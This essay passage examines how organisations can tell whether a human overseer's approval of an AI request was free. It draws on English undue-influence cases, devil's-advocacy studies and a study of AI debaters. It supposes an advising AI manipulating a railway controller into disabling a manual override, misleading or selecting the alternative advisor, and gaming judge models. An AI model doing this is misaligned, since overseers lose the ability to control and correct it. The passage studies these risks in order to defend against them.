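The small model catches slightly more mistakes than the capable one, but the difference is too small to rely on. It also raises more than five times as many mistaken objections. An overseer who had to investigate each one would soon be tempted to ignore them, which would make the extra independence useless. When the second judge agrees, the chance of a mistake falls from 11% to about 7% with the small model and 6% with the capable one, so agreement from either is only modestly reassuring.

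The estimate covers only honest mistakes. A manipulative AI might learn which arguments fool models like itself, and these would mislead the capable judge more than the small one. But the small model might be easier to fool in general, and it may miss a subtle flaw however independent it is.

Specialized training could ease the trade-off. Goel and colleagues trained small models for particular tasks, then used their answers to train larger ones. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes, which suggests that the small models had learned something the larger ones hadn't. A small trusted model trained thoroughly on payment software might catch faults that a more capable general model misses, provided it isn't trained on the advising AI's answers.

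## Independent legal advice and assigned dissent

People used second advisors as a check on influence long before AI. For two centuries, English courts have decided whether people who gave away their money or signed a guarantee did so freely, often considering what a meeting with an outside lawyer proves. The lawyer resembles a weaker trusted model, because both advise on the decision without having to take a side. Committees have used something closer to an assigned opponent by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against a plan.

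### How the courts presume undue influence

An English court can cancel a gift or contract obtained through undue influence. In the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the leading modern decision, Lord Nicholls described two forms of it. One is open pressure, such as unlawful threats. The other arises when one person trusts another to look after her affairs and he takes advantage of that trust, perhaps without pressing her at all. In either case, the court asks how she came to want the transaction and whether she chose it freely. She doesn't have to show that it was a bad one.

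Influence of the second kind leaves little evidence, so the courts shift the burden of proof. If she shows that she trusted him with her affairs and that the transaction calls for explanation, the court will infer undue influence unless he produces evidence to the contrary. A child's birthday present to a parent needs no explanation, but a gift of everything the child owns does. He needs a stronger explanation the worse the transaction is for her.

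An organisation could adopt a similar rule. Suppose an AI has planned a railway's timetable for years, and the controller who oversees it trusts its judgment. Nobody needs to ask why she approves a two-minute change to a departure. But if she lets the AI disable the manual override on a busy line, the railway could treat her approval as invalid until it has evidence that she decided independently. The railway wouldn't have to prove that the AI manipulated her.

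*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) shows how far the courts would take this presumption. Miss Allcard joined a Protestant sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave property to its superior, Miss Skinner. After leaving, she asked for it back. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the trial judge had ruled against her. The evidence was that she was unusually intelligent, had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer, and knew exactly what she had done. On appeal, Lord Justice Lindley also found no proof that anyone had influenced her beyond what came with life in the sisterhood. But he decided she had made her gifts under pressure she couldn't resist while it lasted. She still lost, because she had waited too long to claim.

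The Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) includes Lindley's explanation of what an independent adviser could have done for a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood and promised to give up her property. Nobody had told her that the promise wasn't legally binding, or that she couldn't recover the property if she left the sisterhood. Nobody could say what she would have done if she had known. She lacked advice about her power to refuse. An overseer may need similar advice if an AI has led them to think that refusing would be pointless or against the rules.

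The sisterhood also had a rule against seeking outside advice without the superior's consent. A passage from the case in legalguide.ie's *Undue Influence Remedies* describes this rule as one that "invites great suspicion", though the judge found no evidence of how it worked in practice. An organisation should be equally suspicious if its advising AI decides who else can reach the overseer, whether or not the AI has ever kept anyone out.

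In *Hammond v Osborn*, Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies, relied on a neighbour, Susan Osborn, for meals and help with his bills. He gave her £297,005, about 92% of his liquid assets. He had first raised the idea almost a year earlier, and the trial judge found that she had done nothing to encourage it. But nobody told him how much he was giving away, or that cashing in his investments would bring a tax bill of nearly £50,000, more than the roughly £27,000 he had left in cash.

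The Court of Appeal cancelled the gift because the donor hadn't made it after "full, free and informed thought". One of the judges quoted a textbook: "The problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence." Similarly, after years of good service from an AI, an overseer might herself propose giving it more power, and researchers who searched the AI's messages for manipulation would find nothing.

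In both cases, the trial judge had found that the decision was made freely. The appeal judges largely accepted his account of the facts but disagreed with that conclusion. Researchers who classify approvals as manipulated or free should expect similar disagreements.

### Advisers who lacked the facts

Unlike Pritler, who had no advice at all, the donor in *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1929) had a lawyer. She was an elderly woman who couldn't read, and she gave land in Singapore to a nephew who managed her affairs. The lawyer established that she understood the deed and was entering into it freely. But he didn't ask enough questions to learn that the land was almost everything she owned, and he didn't tell her that she could leave it to her nephew in a will instead. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Britain's colonies, held that the gift failed. *Fiduciary Relationships*,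 a commentary on the case, adds that the lawyer had acted in good faith.

A weaker trusted model could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the railway's model reads the AI's request to disable the override on one line, confirms that the controller understands it and raises no objection. The model has no information that the AI already has the same permission on every other line. Its advice is honest and independent, but it covers a much smaller decision than the one she is making.

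The Privy Council's two criticisms suggest questions that even a weak model can ask. How much would the AI control in total if the overseer approved, and would an arrangement she could reverse serve the same purpose? The woman could have left the gift in her will, which she could have changed later, and the controller could disable the override for one night of engineering work instead of permanently. The lawyer failed because he didn't ask, not because the nephew was cleverer, so a model less capable than the AI could still do better than the lawyer if it has access to the answers.

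An advisor's questions don't help if the answers are false. In a more recent case, a man called Neville transferred his home to someone called Bradley after a solicitor, a lawyer who advises clients directly, explained the consequences. According to the law firm Anthony Collins, someone had misled the solicitor into believing that the property was empty. The solicitor's written note was also too legalistic and didn't make clear that Neville couldn't take the gift back. Shoosmiths' *Lessons to be learned concerning presumed undue influence* reports that the transfer left Neville and his partner with less than half of their capital. The judge cancelled the transfer because the solicitor's involvement hadn't removed Bradley's influence. An AI that wants an approval has a similar reason to mislead the alternative advisor, which may be easier than misleading the overseer.

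The person who benefits from a gift may also choose the advisor. The Chancery Division's *Pesticcio v Huet* (2003) concerned Bernard Pesticcio, a disabled man in a nursing home who gave his sister his house, which made up over 90% of his assets. The sister or her daughter had first contacted the solicitor, whom they knew from a pub they ran. The solicitor discussed the gift with him without his sister there, but the gift still failed. In the 2004 appeal, *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, the judges said that a solicitor's advice must be "relevant and effective" in freeing the person from the influence. Similarly, an advising AI shouldn't select the alternative advisor, write its instructions or decide which documents it receives.

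### What it proves if the client still signs

*Etridge* covered eight appeals, seven of them by or against wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. When the banks tried to take the homes, the wives said they had signed under their husbands' undue influence. The banks generally relied on a solicitor's confirmation that he had explained the documents.

Lord Nicholls accepted that outside advice usually gives people a proper understanding of what they are about to do. But someone can understand a transaction fully and still act under another person's influence, so the advice doesn't by itself prove that they decided freely. Whether the advice had "an emancipating effect" depends on all the evidence.

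A wife who sees a solicitor and then signs is much like an overseer who hears an alternative advisor and approves again. The House of Lords treated her signature as evidence whose weight depends on the advice she received, which agrees with the earlier calculations. If the solicitor only reads the document aloud, her signature is almost no evidence that she decided freely.

The wives' lawyers argued that the advice was often of this kind, that the banks knew it, and that the whole system was a charade. The House of Lords responded by setting out the minimum a solicitor should do. He should see the wife face to face, without her husband, and use plain language. He should explain that she could lose her home, tell her how much she might owe, and make clear that the decision is hers alone. He should then ask whether she wants to go ahead or have him negotiate, for example for a lower limit on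 her liability. If the bank won't give him the information he needs, he should refuse to confirm that he has advised her.

Most of this would work for an alternative advisor. The last rule may be the most useful, because a weak model often can't tell whether a proposal is safe. If the railway treats silence as consent, the AI gains whenever the model is confused. Letting the model withhold confirmation until it has the records it asked for gives the AI a reason to provide them.

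The Lords rejected the lower court's stricter rule, which required a solicitor to satisfy himself that his client was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her if he wasn't satisfied and she insisted on going ahead. Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far, because solicitors aren't equipped to investigate a marriage, many wives would be outraged by the questions, and every couple would bear the expense of protecting what was presumably a small minority. He added that a solicitor can advise a client without approving of her decision, since adults may make unwise decisions for their own reasons. A solicitor should withdraw only in exceptional cases, when it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging his client.

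Lord Bingham expected these steps to almost eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her. This matches the earlier conclusion that an alternative advisor can counter trickery more easily than pressure.

The procedure in *Etridge* mainly determines when a bank can rely on a signature. An organisation that uses an advising AI may be in the bank's position, because it wants approvals it can defend later. It could make sure that an alternative advisor had spoken to every overseer and still not know which of them the AI had manipulated, although the overseers would at least know more about what they were approving.

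Solicitors and bankers have worked with these rules for almost 25 years (Mishcon de Reya, *Undue influence and joint borrowers*, 2025). But law reports can't show how often the advice works, because most reported cases involve someone who signed and later lost money. A wife who refuses to sign after hearing the solicitor has nothing to sue over, and neither does one who signs under pressure but whose husband's business does well.

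### People who are told to disagree

In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed with their group prompted it to find more and better solutions than people who took the role of devil's advocate did. An assigned dissenter may therefore be better than none but worse than a sincere one. However, both findings concern the quality of people's thinking, and neither shows whether a dissenter can undo manipulation.

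An organisation that wanted a sincere objector could ask several models for their opinions in private and choose one that opposes the proposal. But if it asks enough models, it will nearly always find an objector. Suppose each of ten models wrongly objects to 10% of good proposals, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one objects to a given good proposal is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The objector would be sincere, but the overseer could learn little from its objection without also knowing how many models had approved.

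### AI debaters who don't believe their own case

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied how sincerity affects AI advisors. They asked four models 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether to break the law to keep a promise. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which no model's answer changed after rewording. They treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another, arguing both for and against their own views, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winners.

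All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If assigned opponents are also more persuasive when they believe their case, they would be more useful as a check. They would argue less persuasively against a proposal they thought was sound than against one they thought was dangerous, so overseers would withdraw fewer good approvals than bad ones.

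The result may simply reflect the judge's own views. The judge tended to choose the same side of a question whichever model argued for it. In debates where both models wrote at the same time, an average of 84.5% of its 24 verdicts on each question went the same way. If the judge shared most of the debaters' moral views, a model arguing for its own view would usually also be arguing for the judge's, and could win for that reason rather than because it was sincere. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need questions on which the judge and the debaters disagree.

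The researchers also had GPT-5 compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view. GPT-5 usually preferred the arguments against, which it rated as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, although they doubt that findings about human liars apply to AI. A model may also need more evidence when it defends the less obvious side. Either way, an organisation that chose its assigned opponent by reading sample arguments might be most impressed by objections that the opponent didn't believe.

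Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose its side and gave it a description of a judge who would disagree with its beliefs. The models often switched to the side the judge was supposed to favour. They rarely argued against their own view when they had no description of the judge. Similarly, an advisor that is free to agree and knows the controller has just approved the AI's request may support her decision because it expects her to like agreement. The railway could hide her decision from the advisor or assign it the opposing side.

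The order of speaking also mattered. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker could answer the first in every round and had the last word. In five of the six pairings of models, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. If order made no difference, it would have won about 145 of the 290 debates in each pairing. An organisation that uses follow-up hearings could measure this effect by reversing the order for a random half of its overseers in an exercise.

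All of these judges were language models, and Carro and colleagues describe the knowledge gap between the debaters and the judge as quite small. The people in Nemeth's groups knew that the devil's advocate was playing a part, as overseers would know about an assigned opponent, but the AI judge had no such information about the debaters. It is therefore still unclear whether people would find an AI less persuasive when it argues against its own view.

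### Why the comparison with lawyers flatters AI

A solicitor has something to lose if he advises badly. The eighth appeal in *Etridge* came from a wife's claim for damages against her solicitor, though the House of Lords decided it in the solicitor's favour. The Law Society's *Undue influence* reports that many negligence claims have arisen because solicitors treated this kind of advice as little more than a formality. So the risk of a claim doesn't guarantee good advice, but it gives a solicitor a reason to ask awkward questions that the husband and the bank would rather he didn't. An AI advisor can't pay damages or lose a licence. A court might hold its developer liable, but the developer might respond by making the advisor warn against everything.

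Liability can discourage people from giving advice. The banks in *Etridge* were best placed to explain the debts, as Lord Nicholls acknowledged, but they avoided private meetings with the wives because they feared lawsuits over what their staff said. A company that sells an alternative advisor might similarly limit it to vague statements that nobody could prove wrong.

Solicitors also aren't usually much less capable than the person whose influence they are checking. A solicitor probably understands a bank guarantee at least as well as the husband who wants his wife to sign it. When legal advice failed, the cause was usually a missing fact, a careless explanation or an influence too strong to remove in one conversation. A weaker trusted model could fail for any of these reasons, and also because it can't follow the advising AI's argument.

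Courts can also examine a decision afterwards and reverse it, which an overseer's organisation may be unable to do. In *Hammond v Osborn*, the judges had bank records, letters and three days of evidence, and they ordered the return of a gift that Pritler had made more than two years earlier. If the controller lets an AI disable an override and two trains collide, an investigation can establish that she didn't decide freely, but it can't undo her approval. Before an irreversible approval takes effect, the railway would need the kind of evidence that a court demands afterwards, including what she knew, who else she spoke to and whether anyone told her she could refuse.
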